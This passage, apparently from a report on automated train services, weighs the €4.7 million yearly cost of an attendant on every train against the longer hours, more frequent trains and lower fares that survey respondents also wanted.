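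Most passengers seem to want an attendant on board, but in the cost example, putting one on every train would add about €4.7 million a year compared with roving staff. That extra cost would make it harder to afford other changes respondents wanted from automation, including longer operating hours, more frequent trains and lower fares. They rated lower fares 4.10 out of 5, just behind the other two.
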